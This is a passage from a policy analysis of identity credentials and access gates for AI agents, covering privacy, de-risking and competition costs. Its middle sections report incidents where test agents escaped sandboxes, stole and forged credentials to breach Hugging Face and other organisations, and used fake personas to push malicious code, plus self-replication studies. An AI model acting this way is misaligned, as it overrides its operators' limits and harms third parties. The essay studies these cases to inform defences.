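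Agents also change more than the things these other credentials identify. A new setting or instruction can alter what an agent does, whereas a web address stays the same when its owner redesigns the site. One way of dealing with changes of ownership and stolen keys has been to shorten the life of web certificates. Their maximum life fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and is due to reach 47 days in 2029. But an agent can receive new instructions in a second, so it could effectively become a different agent before even a one-day credential expires.

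## Which harmful agents a gate would stop

Knowing who is responsible for an AI agent helps much more against some harmful agents than others, and only if the agent has to pass a gate. AI agents attacked several real organisations in 2026, and the reports on those attacks show fairly well where a gate would have mattered.

### Four kinds of harmful agent

| Harmful agent | Example | What the gate does |
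|---|---|---|
| Has a valid credential but exceeds its authority | Calder Laboratory's agent orders too many chips, or misuses chips it was allowed to rent | Prevents the oversized order and makes the misuse traceable |
| Uses a credential that is stolen, rented or obtained through a front | A criminal's agent presents the laboratory's credential | Delays the agent, and may lead investigators to the wrong person |
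| Has no principal | A copy of a model keeps running after the company that launched it has closed | Prevents entry, unless the agent deceives an issuer |
| Runs where nobody checks | An agent runs on hacked home computers | Nothing where it runs, but may block it from a guarded system elsewhere |

A gate can check an order against the agent's spending limit, but it can't detect how the agent will use the chips. Phone companies have the same problem with robocalls that carry valid signatures. Knowing the principal's name still helps, because a laboratory that expects to be sued over its agents' actions has a reason to supervise them. It helps much less if the principal has no money or doesn't mind being caught.

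A harmful agent could pass the gate with a credential that was stolen, rented or issued to a front company. If the private key is in a secure chip, a thief can't use the credential just by copying it. Renting is harder to prevent, because the holder cooperates. A student might let a stranger's agent use her credential for $500, and investigators would find a student with no money and little idea of what the agent did. A front company costs more to set up and may hide the real principal for longer. In each case, the agent can keep working until someone notices and cancels the credential, and for longer if the operator relies on stored checks.

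An agent with no principal can't get a credential honestly, because the issuer has no legal person to check. But it might deceive an issuer or pay someone to apply, and it would then look like any other agent with a front. Fewer agents probably lack a principal than it might seem, since someone launches nearly every agent and a court may hold that person responsible even after they abandon it.

To stop an agent running on an unchecked machine, a gate has to guard the systems the agent acts on. An agent on a hacked home computer never orders chips from a cloud company, so a gate on those orders doesn't affect it. A gate on a control system can still block it, wherever it runs.

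### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The tests ran with some safeguards switched off, in sandboxes (virtual computers isolated from the internet). According to the company's technical report, agents found a flaw in an internal service for software packages and used it to reach the internet on 8 July. Two days later, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

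These agents had a principal, OpenAI, but they went beyond their task and used other people's credentials, which worked for whoever held them. A gate that required the holder to sign a fresh random number would have blocked the agents unless they also had the users' private keys. This might have prevented their initial access, but it would not have fixed the flaws in how Hugging Face's servers processed uploaded data, which gave the agents most of their later access.

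The agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put online without requiring a login. An identity check by Modal would not have stopped them, because the customer was genuine. An agent that breaks into a genuine customer's program can use that customer's computing power without placing an order, so a gate that checks new orders would not stop it.

Many of OpenAI's test programs shared one credential for the package service, and in June agents exploited a flaw to gain administrator access with it. The company removed the shared credential from new research programs in early July, but by 8 July agents were exchanging messages through a part of the service that didn't require a login. On 13 July, agents obtained the key that the service used to sign credentials and forged administrator credentials with it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident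 and the road ahead* (2026).

If an issuer of agent credentials suffered the same theft as DigiNotar, cancelling the forged credentials one by one wouldn't stop the thief from signing new ones. The issuer would have to replace its key, and every operator would have to stop trusting the old one.

Writing limits into a credential would not have restrained these agents either. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized," and the attack went on. Such limits work only if a separate program enforces them.

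The main failures here were a faulty sandbox and people's misjudgment of early warnings, rather than the lack of an identity check. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff traced it to the evaluation and found that agents were using the package service as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

An identity credential could have helped show who was running the agents. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without naming an attacker. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, nine days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server.

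If the agents had presented OpenAI's credential, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the first day, before the agents gained administrator-level access to Hugging Face's systems on 12 July. But the agents logged in as ordinary users, so a gate that checked only self-declared agents would not have required a credential from them. The server's name was in the records, so a public directory of whom to call about each server might have provided much of the same benefit at a lower cost.

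Identifying the company was only the first step in the investigation. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board (Greenblatt, 2026). According to METR's full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. A separate credential for each running agent would have made the agents easier to tell apart, at least until they started sharing stolen credentials.

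### Anthropic's three breached organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, another AI developer, to review records of its own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July and found by the next day that its models had broken into three outside organisations, which it notified on 27 July. The models had been solving "capture the flag" exercises, in which they search for hidden text on another machine, and the exercises should have had no connection to the internet. PBS reports that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and that the earliest incidents dated from April.

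Connecting the break-ins to Anthropic therefore took up to three months, much longer than in the Hugging Face case. According to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), two of the organisations had not noticed the break-ins.

A log of agents' credentials could have reduced those months to hours, but an organisation that protects a server with a weak password is unlikely to run an access gate, and one that misses a break-in is unlikely to read the gate's log. A better password or a properly sealed test would have prevented the harm with less effort.

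In both cases, the developer's own records settled who was responsible, because OpenAI and Anthropic could review what their agents had written and done. If a criminal had run a downloaded model on a private machine, no developer would have had such records to give the victims. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. Credentials would then help investigators more, because fewer attackers would leave records with a large company, but the attackers who left none would also be the least willing to show a credential.

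### Fake identities in the AI Security Institute's tests

Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet during a cybersecurity exercise run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models. This happened in ten of the exercise's 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

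In the most serious of these actions, an agent tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer changes to. According to Scientific American, the agent researched the project's maintainers, created fake online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. A maintainer noticed that the code was malicious and rejected it. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), all the attempts failed and no harm is known to have resulted.

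Of these cases, this is the one that an identity check came closest to preventing. The maintainer was dealing with people who did not exist, and requiring every contributor to prove their identity would probably have stopped the agent at its first message. But the agent posed as several humans, so a gate for declared agents would not have applied to it. The target was also a volunteer project, not a chip cluster or a control system. Many such projects accept work from pseudonymous strangers and would lose contributors if they asked for identification.

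The maintainer judged the code without needing to know who had sent it, but that kind of review isn't a reliable defence either. In 2024 an engineer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the XZ maintainer's trust, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group responsible.

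### Can an agent find computing power without a principal?

The July agents all ran on computers their developers or testers provided. An agent without a principal would have to find its own computers. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of an AI agent doing this, so the evidence comes from tests.

In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI model would need to copy itself to new machines and keep the copies running. The seven models it tested were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating cloud companies' websites. They were weak at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true in only nine groups.

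The models also often failed know-your-customer identity checks, though a cloud company's website did not stop them. This is the most direct evidence that a gate could stop an agent without a principal. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and is now several generations old.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests used simplified versions of tasks such as passing an identity check to buy computing power. AISI thought that an agent in the real world would have to complete several of these tasks in a row undetected, and that models could not yet do so.

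In May 2026 the research group Palisade reported that one of Anthropic's models had copied itself to other machines in 81% of attempts. According to the website Live in the Future, the researchers had told the agents to replicate, and every target had suitable chips and ran a program with a known weakness that a competent administrator would have fixed. The models did not have to buy anything, so the result measures how well they could break into badly protected machines. It does not show whether they could pass an identity check, but it suggests that some agents may not need to.

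### Copying without a data centre

Arbel and colleagues base much of their hope for control on AI systems needing computing power to run, but that power doesn't have to come from a data centre. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported Anthropic's experiments with small models and ordinary internet-connected devices in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They concluded that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves between such devices, and that this would be hard to stop because there would be no central point to switch off.

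The study tested parts of that process separately. A model with 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* adds that a somewhat larger model ran across 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

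In another test, the researchers set up eight unprotected simulated devices. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, spread from device to device and reached all eight in four of five trials, and seven in the other. It was far too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. No other openly available model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

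The experiments therefore did not show a small model copying itself across real household devices without help. Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance on the simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Even if the prediction is right, the agents could still fail on real devices, because the test left out some of the security those devices have (The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*).

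Zhou and Freeman expect such an agent to spread slowly, taking days to double its numbers. But if it doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month, provided there were enough vulnerable devices. There may be enough, because Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that a network of hacked devices found in 2025 included more than 1.8 million Android devices.

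Guarding large nodes may therefore limit what agents can do without permission, but it cannot by itself stop them from existing. Even 1.8 million television boxes like those in the study would form only 120,000 groups of 15, and each group would take most of an hour to write a page or two. Such a network might send large numbers of fraudulent messages, but it would be poorly suited to running the most capable models or training a better one. An agent that wanted to do either would have a strong reason to look for a data centre.

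### How much computing power the gates would cover

A few large companies control much of the world's computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies owned about 80% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its data, up from 40% in 2019. About 75% of the total performance was in the United States and 15% in China. These shares are approximate because the data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total. Synergy Research estimated in late 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a little over 60% of business spending on cloud infrastructure.

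If those three companies required credentials, gates would cover more than half of the market by spending. The number of chips left outside the gates matters more than their share of the market. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. If gates covered 90% of that, chips equivalent to more than 1.5 million H100s would remain outside them, enough for at least 1,500 clusters of a thousand. Most of those chips would not be for rent, because their owners use them or have promised them to customers, but an agent would need to find only one willing seller.

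Whether a gate would stop a harmful agent depends on how much computing power the agent needs. Very few companies can supply 100,000 chips together, and each would know a lot about anyone who asked for that many, with or without an agent credential. Many smaller cloud companies can supply a thousand. An agent running one copy of a large model needs far fewer. A model the size of GLM-5.2 takes up about 1,500 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on about 20 H100s.

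A threshold for chip orders can cover large training runs fairly well, but a single copy of a dangerous model running on twenty chips could go nearly three weeks before reaching the 10,000 chip-hours suggested earlier as an example. To catch that copy on its first day, an operator would have to check every order above 480 chip-hours, including those from many ordinary customers such as small firms and university groups.

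### Computing power for cryptocurrency

Some services rent out computing power to anyone who pays in cryptocurrency, without asking for proof of identity. Some are small hosting companies that advertise privacy and ask for little more than an email address. Others are online markets that connect customers with many separate machine owners. On Akash Network, for example, owners bid for a customer's job, and the customer can pay from a cryptocurrency wallet. No single company owns all the machines, so ordering one company to install a gate would not cover them all.

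These markets are small compared with the big cloud companies. Akash had hundreds of AI chips on offer in 2025, so an order for a thousand would have been hard to fill. Advertised figures are also unreliable. In 2024 another market, io.net, discovered that attackers had registered large numbers of chips that did not exist. A customer who needs a thousand chips working closely together for two weeks can't easily assemble them from strangers' spare machines, but such a market may suit a customer who needs only 20.

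Paying in cryptocurrency doesn't guarantee anonymity. Most cryptocurrencies record payments on a public ledger, and exchanges that convert them into ordinary money usually have to identify their customers. After criminals extorted 75 bitcoin from the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the US Justice Department traced the payment and recovered about 64 bitcoin. But an agent that earned cryptocurrency and spent it directly on chips might never need an exchange. Hadfield and colleagues worry about this possibility, because cryptocurrencies have no identity check built in, and nobody can reverse a payment after discovering a fraud.

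### Higher costs or hidden agents

A gate that covers only some compute providers can still help by making harmful agents more expensive to run. Suppose an agent without a principal rents 20 chips at $2.50 an hour each, or $1,200 a day, and earns $1,500 a day from online fraud. Its profit is $300 a day, so after four days it can pay for a second copy's first day. If the large cloud companies refuse it and renting anonymously costs $4 an hour per chip, its rent rises to $1,920 a day. It then loses $420 a day, and savings of $10,000 would last less than a month.

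These prices and earnings are invented, and nobody knows what a real agent could earn. But the example shows why a gate with gaps can still matter. An agent that copies itself has to earn more than it spends, so a moderate price increase can turn its growth into decline. The same increase would barely deter a criminal who needs chips only once, and it would not affect an agent that steals its computing power. A thousand chips for two weeks would cost the criminal $504,000 more, which is acceptable to someone who expects a $5 million ransom.

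The case against partial coverage is that it drives the worst agents to places where nobody can watch them. A large cloud company keeps billing records, can monitor its machines and can stop a job within minutes. An agent running on thousands of hacked television boxes has no supplier for the police to call. Hadfield and colleagues similarly warn that strict payment limits may push agents towards less regulated financial systems. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside their framework as one of its limitations.

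An earlier case of refusing service supports both arguments. McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included criminals who controlled networks of hacked computers. In November 2008, after a journalist presented evidence about those customers, the two companies that supplied most of McColo's internet connection cut it off. The world's spam fell by about two-thirds almost overnight, because so many criminals depended on one company. By the following March, spammers had found other hosts and rebuilt their networks, and spam was back to its earlier level.

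An operator, such as a cloud company, that drives unidentified agents away loses the chance to observe them on its machines. How much it loses depends on how closely it would have watched them. The July incidents suggest that the loss may often be small. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs on the company's own network and let the run continue, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into noticed nothing.

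For small orders, a cloud company could keep some of that visibility by admitting unidentified agents on strict terms, such as a limit of ten chips, no access to the open internet and close monitoring. Agents would then have less reason to move to an unchecked market. But these terms wouldn't suit an agent that needs the internet to earn money or attack someone, so the most dangerous agents might leave anyway. The argument about displacement is much weaker for control systems, because the attacker can't switch to another company's system and the operator gains little from letting it in to watch it.

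## Costs for privacy, access and competition

An access gate also affects honest principals. Calder Laboratory would leave a record with every operator its agents visited, and some people and firms would be unable to get a credential.

### How pairwise identifiers work

Suppose the laboratory's agent rents chips from one cloud company and stores hospital scans with another. If the agent shows both companies the same credential, they can combine their records and work out that the laboratory is probably training a model on the scans, information a competitor might pay well for.

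Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that losing anonymity can put people in danger, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. They add that a leaked log of agents' activity could show attackers which agents are worth hijacking and which services those agents use often. They conclude that linking agents to legal identities may not be appropriate for every use.

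The best answer to the privacy objection is the pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID), which an agent uses with only one operator. Hadfield and colleagues based their August 2026 proposal on it. The laboratory registers itself and its agent with an independent registry, which could then generate a random identifier for each operator.

| | Identifiers it holds | What it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour Cloud | 4F81 | Agent 4F81 rented a thousand chips |
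| Summit Cloud | C92E | Agent C92E stored 40,000 scans |
| Registry | 4F81 and C92E | Both identifiers belong to Calder Laboratory's agent |

If Harbour and Summit compare their customer lists, the agent's identifiers don't match. The agent also needs a separate key pair for each company, because a shared public key would let them link its records as easily as a shared identifier would. Harbour sees the same identifier, 4F81, each time the agent returns, so it can recognise a customer that pays its bills or keep out one that it has banned.

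Suppose someone attacks a hospital using the chips that 4F81 rented. The hospital goes to court, and the registry discloses that 4F81 belongs to Calder Laboratory. It should not disclose C92E, because the stored scans have nothing to do with the attack. Hadfield and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data in escrow, where a neutral third party holds it and releases it only through due legal process after an agent has caused harm.

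Even with PPIDs, Harbour and Summit can match the agent if it pays both of them with the same card or connects to both from the same internet address. A company that lets customers pay later will also want a name. Hadfield and colleagues accept that an agent moving large sums may have to reveal its principal.

PPIDs also help an agent that splits a large order between many operators, because the operators can't add up its purchases. An exception that lets operators match identifiers could address this. NIST's definition of PPIDs, reproduced in CSF Tools' *IA-4(8): Pairwise Pseudonymous Identifiers*, allows matching if organisations can show a relationship that justifies an operational need, or if everyone involved consents. But if every pair of cloud companies claimed such a need, the identifiers would no longer protect anyone's privacy.

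### Proving a fact without revealing the rest

Selective disclosure lets an agent show some fields of its credential and hide the others. In one common method, the issuer scrambles each field with its own random number and signs the list of results. To show a field, the agent sends the operator the field's text and random number. The operator scrambles them in the same way and checks that the result is on the signed list. The agent can then show Harbour that it is allowed to rent chips without revealing the laboratory's name. Ramil and colleagues think this matters in audits and when agents delegate contracts, where disclosing everything is unnecessary and may be dangerous.

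A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes using such proofs to keep personal details hidden while establishing facts such as that a holder is not under sanctions or that a credential has not expired.

A simpler technique shows how something like this is possible. The laboratory's agent has a spending limit of $900,000, which the laboratory wants to hide from suppliers in case they raise their prices. The issuer picks a secret number and scrambles it 90 times, once for each $10,000 of the limit, using a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. It signs the final result and gives the agent the secret number. To prove it can spend $840,000, the agent scrambles the secret number six times and sends Harbour the result. Harbour scrambles that another 84 times and gets the number the issuer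 signed. Harbour then knows the limit is at least $840,000, but not the exact amount.

The signed number in this example never changes, so Harbour and Summit could use it to recognise the same agent. A full zero-knowledge proof can hide the issuer's signature too. Otsuka and colleagues list such proofs among emerging techniques for agents and say they can stop operators from linking an agent's visits. But an operator that can't link visits can't ban anyone, so a gate would probably combine the proof with a PPID.

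These proofs also give an agent little privacy if few others could have made the same proof. If only one customer of Northern Credentials may rent a thousand chips, proof of that permission identifies the customer. Some designs that Otsuka and colleagues describe include a hash of the agent's model in its identity document, so an agent with an unusual model would be easy to recognise.

### What the registry can see

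A-SIT, an Austrian centre for information security, distinguishes between unlinkability, where services can't trace a user from one to another, and unobservability, where the identity provider can't watch what the user does. PPIDs provide unlinkability, but if Harbour asks the registry about 4F81 at every visit, the registry builds up a record of the agent's business.

Americans have had the same argument about digital driving licences. The ACLU's *Digital Identity Leaders and Privacy Experts Sound the Alarm* objects to licences that "phone home" by notifying the government whenever someone shows them. StateScoop quotes the campaign's warning that such a capability, even if inactive, "will eventually be used". Operators still need to check for cancelled credentials, but the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Nearly 100 Experts Are Saying "No Phone Home"* says that private ways of doing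 so are already in use.

For example, the registry can publish the status of all its credentials in one file. At one bit per credential, a million credentials take up 125 kilobytes. Harbour can download the file every minute and look up 4F81 without telling the registry which agent it is dealing with.

Even a registry that keeps no record of these checks has to store the link between 4F81 and the laboratory, or nobody could trace the agent after an attack. A thief who copied those links could learn the principal behind every identifier and which operators each principal used, but would still need Harbour's records to find out what the agent did there. The registry could limit the damage by encrypting the links and giving half of the key to the escrow holder, so that a thief would have to break into both. A government could still order both to hand over their halves, so someone who fears a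 particular government needs a registry and an escrow holder outside its reach.

### Who may ask for a name

A registry also needs a way to decide which requests to disclose names are justified. Companies that register web addresses already make such decisions, because they keep many owners' details private. ICANN, which coordinates the web's naming system, ran a two-year pilot of a central service through which police, trademark owners and others could request those details. Companies approved 26% of the more than 3,700 requests and denied 55% (ICANN, 2026). The rest were partly approved or were for details that were already public. The real refusal rate is probably lower, since OpenSRS, a wholesaler of web addresses, says that companies had to record misdirected requests as denials.

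In ICANN's RDRS pilot, law enforcement made only 16% of the requests, while intellectual property accounted for 32%. A registry of agents would probably also receive many requests from businesses with commercial disputes. The pilot had no system for authenticating the people who made requests. ICANN's *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025) recommends adding one, starting with law enforcement. It also records complaints that different companies made inconsistent decisions.

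Approved requests took about 14 days on average in the pilot's early months, according to ICANN's *Registration Data Request Service Usage Metrics* (2024). That is fast enough for a lawsuit but too slow to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where agents did their damage in less than a week. A registry would need an emergency procedure for attacks in progress, and a judge should review each use afterwards, because anyone who wants to unmask a critic will claim urgency.

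### Who could not get a credential

Some honest people can't produce the documents that an issuer would ask for. About 1.1 million adults in Britain had no payment account in May 2022, according to *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024), a review by the country's financial regulator, the FCA. Some didn't want one, but consumer groups told the FCA that banks had refused people for lacking a common document, such as a utility bill with their address. Charities also struggled, partly because roles such as treasurer didn't fit the banks' application forms. Issuers that copied the banks' procedures would probably exclude many of the same applicants.

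A small open-source project may not be a legal entity. If its volunteers share an agent that tests their code, one of them would have to become its principal and accept responsibility for whatever it does. A non-profit foundation could take on that role for many projects, if it could afford the insurance. Independent researchers who want to test a cloud company's safeguards may not want to give that company their names first.

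Dissidents could face the greatest danger. If each country ran the registry for its own residents, as Blycha and colleagues propose, a journalist might have to register her agent with the government she was investigating. Exile might not solve the problem. *De-banking update* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Gherson, reports that a study for the European Parliament identified "financial transnational repression" as an emerging issue. A foreign issuer could help the journalist if operators trusted it and it didn't require papers from her own government.

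A firm with valid identity documents can also be refused access because operators don't recognise any issuer in its country. This can happen even when no law requires it, as it has in banking.

### When banks drop whole groups

The US Treasury defines de-risking roughly as ending or restricting business with broad categories of customers instead of assessing each customer's risk, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Treasury Publishes Study on De-Risking*. Thomson Reuters reports that the Treasury found the problem most acute for money-transfer businesses, non-profits in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few transactions. Many of these customers are expensive to check and bring in little profit.

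The same calculation could lead a cloud company to refuse honest laboratories. Suppose Harbour could serve 200 laboratories in a country whose company register is unreliable. Each laboratory would bring in $1,000 of profit a year before the cost of a proper check, which is $1,500 a year. Harbour would lose $100,000 a year by checking and serving them all, so it would do better to refuse them all without checking, even if 199 of them are honest.

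As Britain's relations with Somalia, Iran and Russia worsened, banks wrote to previously blameless customers from those countries who live in Britain to say that their accounts would close, according to APPG on Fair Business Banking (2024), a group of British members of parliament. Total account closures in Britain rose from 45,091 in 2016–17 to an estimated 408,000 in 2023–24, according to Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*.

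Banks also close accounts that are dormant or used by criminals, so that ninefold rise doesn't measure de-risking. The FCA found that these were by far the most common reasons banks gave. It found no evidence that banks had closed accounts over customers' political views, but banks often refused members of certain groups because of general concerns about those groups.

The best evidence of harm comes from international trade. In June 2014, US authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for breaking sanctions, when it had set aside only $1.1 billion. Large banks responded by dropping many of the smaller foreign banks for which they handled international payments. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) compared exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey that were near branches of banks that had been dropped with similar exporters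 elsewhere. The affected firms exported less, made up only part of the loss with sales at home, and eventually cut jobs.

These exporters were not the target of the sanctions, and they generally couldn't solve the problem by switching banks. *Broken Relationships*, a later version of the study by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, finds that small and medium-sized firms suffered especially and that some closed. A large fine for admitting the wrong agent could have a similar effect on small laboratories abroad.

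De-risking can also push customers towards less suitable suppliers. *How the withdrawal of global correspondent banks hurts Emerging Europe* (Borchert, de Haas and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 93 local banks and found that new partners from Russia and Austria only partly replaced those they had lost. Similarly, if the main cloud companies refused honest laboratories, those laboratories might end up with operators that don't check their customers.

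US regulators have long advised banks against dropping broad categories of customers without assessing each one's risk (Greenberg Traurig, 2026), and Australia's financial crime agency discourages closing accounts across whole sectors (AUSTRAC, 2021). Such advice is weak if a bank faces a large fine for accepting a criminal and none for refusing an honest customer. A law on agent credentials could protect operators from liability when they had made a reasonable individual check, which would give them less reason to refuse whole countries.

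### Basic credentials and exemptions

Britain has a partial remedy for people whom banks would otherwise refuse. Nine banks and building societies have to offer basic accounts, which have no fees and no overdraft, and they may refuse an eligible customer only for a few legal reasons. The Financial Conduct Authority reports that people held about 7.4 million of these accounts in June 2023, but it also found that several providers did little to tell customers about them.

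A basic credential could allow a modest amount of computing each month, and selected issuers would have to accept alternative evidence of identity, such as a letter from a university or a homeless shelter. This would help a student with an agent, but not a small foreign laboratory that needed a thousand chips.

Exempting small orders is simpler and protects people who can't safely give anyone their name, but it lets an agent split a large order among several operators. With a threshold of 10,000 chip-hours per operator, an agent could buy 9,000 from each of 38 operators without showing a credential, for a total slightly larger than the laboratory's two-week order.

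Single-use tokens could close much of this gap. ACLU of Utah suggests a similar method for digital driving licences, in which the issuer provides a stack of IDs and the holder shows a different one to each verifier. For computing, an issuer could check a person once and then provide ten tokens a month, each worth 1,000 chip-hours. Operators would share a list of spent tokens so that nobody could use one twice. The person could buy no more than 10,000 chip-hours a month across all operators, and no operator would learn who they were.

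The issuer would have to choose whether to record who received each token. A record would let a court trace an attack, but a government, or anyone who stole the record, could also use it to trace every other recipient. If the issuer kept no record, nobody could trace the attack, and someone who collected tokens from a hundred students could anonymously buy a million chip-hours a month.

### Using the gate against rivals

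Suppose a large cloud company, Summit, operates a gate that checks credentials, issues credentials itself and sells its own AI agents. Summit could admit agents with its own credentials immediately and hold all others for a two-day manual review. It could call this a security measure, but a customer who needed chips that afternoon would have little choice except to buy Summit's credential. If Summit also required agents to disclose which models they used, it would learn which customers were using a competitor's model and could offer them a discount to switch. No general gate of this kind exists, so nobody knows how often companies would do this.

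A few companies could also come to dominate credential issuing. Audits and security cost an issuer about the same however many customers it has. If those costs are $2 million a year, an issuer has to recover $2,000 from each customer if it has a thousand, but only $2 if it has a million. Borchert and colleagues report that high fixed costs have made trade finance very concentrated, with the five largest US banks accounting for 92% of US claims. Demanding more from issuers makes concentration worse. In *AgentDID* (2026), a design for agents' identities, for example, the issuer also checks which language model an agent uses and whether it can use the tools it declares.

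Having many issuers isn't enough if principals choose whichever one does the fewest checks. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often skipped the checks it claimed to do. They cite evidence that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without one. A likely reason is that dishonest websites had more to gain from looking respectable.

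Governments may also pressure whoever runs the credential check. In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop payday lenders, firearms dealers and other legal businesses as customers. Thomson Reuters notes that the department later called the programme "misguided" and ended it in 2017. If three cloud companies controlled most access to computing power, an official could shut out a lawful but unpopular group just by calling those companies.

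Open standards solve only part of this problem. *AgentDID* follows the open standard for decentralised identifiers from the W3C, the web's main standards body. But Summit could fully support that standard and still leave every rival issuer off its trust list. Accrediting several issuers wouldn't prevent this either, unless Summit had to accept them.

Published admission criteria are more useful here, because a rejected issuer can show that it meets them. The same criteria should apply to Summit's own issuing business. They still need independent review, because a rule requiring issuers to have ten years' experience could look like ordinary caution but would exclude every new competitor.

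### Reasons and appeals

Rejected principals and issuers need to be told why, so they can challenge the decision. British banks could traditionally close an account with two months' notice and no explanation. Which? reports that new rules require 90 days' notice and a clear written reason for contracts made from 28 April 2026, with an exception for suspected crime. In Australia, iTnews' *Gov, regulators and banks to make moves on debanking* reports that the government has agreed in principle that customers should get reasons, access to dispute procedures and at least 30 days' notice.

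Appeals find mistakes. Britain's financial ombudsman received 3,858 complaints about de-banking in 2023–24, and the share it upheld rose to 36%. That share doesn't apply to all closures, because customers with a strong case are more likely to complain.

These procedures are too slow for an agent that needs chips this week. An operator could let the agent correct simple errors automatically, have an employee review any remaining dispute within one working day, and offer a smaller number of chips in the meantime. An independent body could hear appeals from issuers and from groups of customers who thought an operator was excluding them all. It could also examine evidence that the operator had withheld from a suspected criminal for good reason.

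A principal using a pseudonym can appeal without giving its name. If its agent signs the appeal with the same key it used to request access, the reviewer can verify that the appeal comes from that pseudonym.

The operator also has to keep accurate records of the reasons for its decisions. The FCA found that some banks had recorded a large share of account refusals and closures under "other", and that many had to correct their stated reasons after checking the files by hand. A gate can automatically record which check an agent failed, but an employee who overrides the gate should have to write down why.

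### People who have to prove they are human

Credential checks can burden people who don't use agents as well as those who do. Hadfield and colleagues warn that identity systems create friction for humans who have to prove that they are not AI agents. They cite a report by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, so websites have some reason to be suspicious.

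The usual test is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Chan and colleagues describe CAPTCHAs as unreliable. They also waste time. If a website gets a million human visits a day and shows a 30-second puzzle on 1% of them, people spend about 83 hours a day on puzzles. Some people will fail, including people with poor eyesight and people who use software to help them browse.

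A website could instead accept a credential that shows only that a real person is responsible. This protects privacy much better than asking for a name, but people would then need a credential to avoid being treated as agents. The ACLU of Utah points out that many people lack a smartphone, reliable internet access or the technical skills, and argues for a right not to use a digital ID.

Chan and colleagues suggest encouraging agents to identify themselves by offering them a separate channel with simpler pages and higher request limits. If most honest agents used it, the website could let more human visitors in without checks. They warned in 2025 that the channel might be needed soon, before agents became good at using ordinary websites. Agents now shop in people's own browsers, so a separate channel would have to be much more convenient to attract them.

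High-value nodes can avoid most of this friction because few people use them directly. For example, it is reasonable to ask an employee to touch a security key before ordering a thousand chips, but not to ask the same of everyone who views the cloud company's price list.

### Three designs compared

| Design | Who learns the principal's name? | Who may be excluded? | What does it give up? |
|---|---|---|---|
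| Full disclosure | Every operator the agent visits | People without accepted papers, and people who can't safely give their name | Privacy, including from operators that compete with the principal |
| Pseudonym with escrow | The registry, and others after a justified request | People whom no recognised issuer will check | Fast tracing, and operators' ability to add up an agent's purchases |
| No credential below a threshold | Nobody, for small orders | Nobody for small orders, but the same people as above for large ones | Tracing of small attacks, and control over orders that an agent splits |

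An operator can use all three for different requests. Harbour could supply a few chips without asking for a credential, accept a PPID for a medium-sized order paid in advance, and require the principal's name before supplying $840,000 of computing on credit. For a control system, an operator should require at least a PPID, whatever the size of the request.

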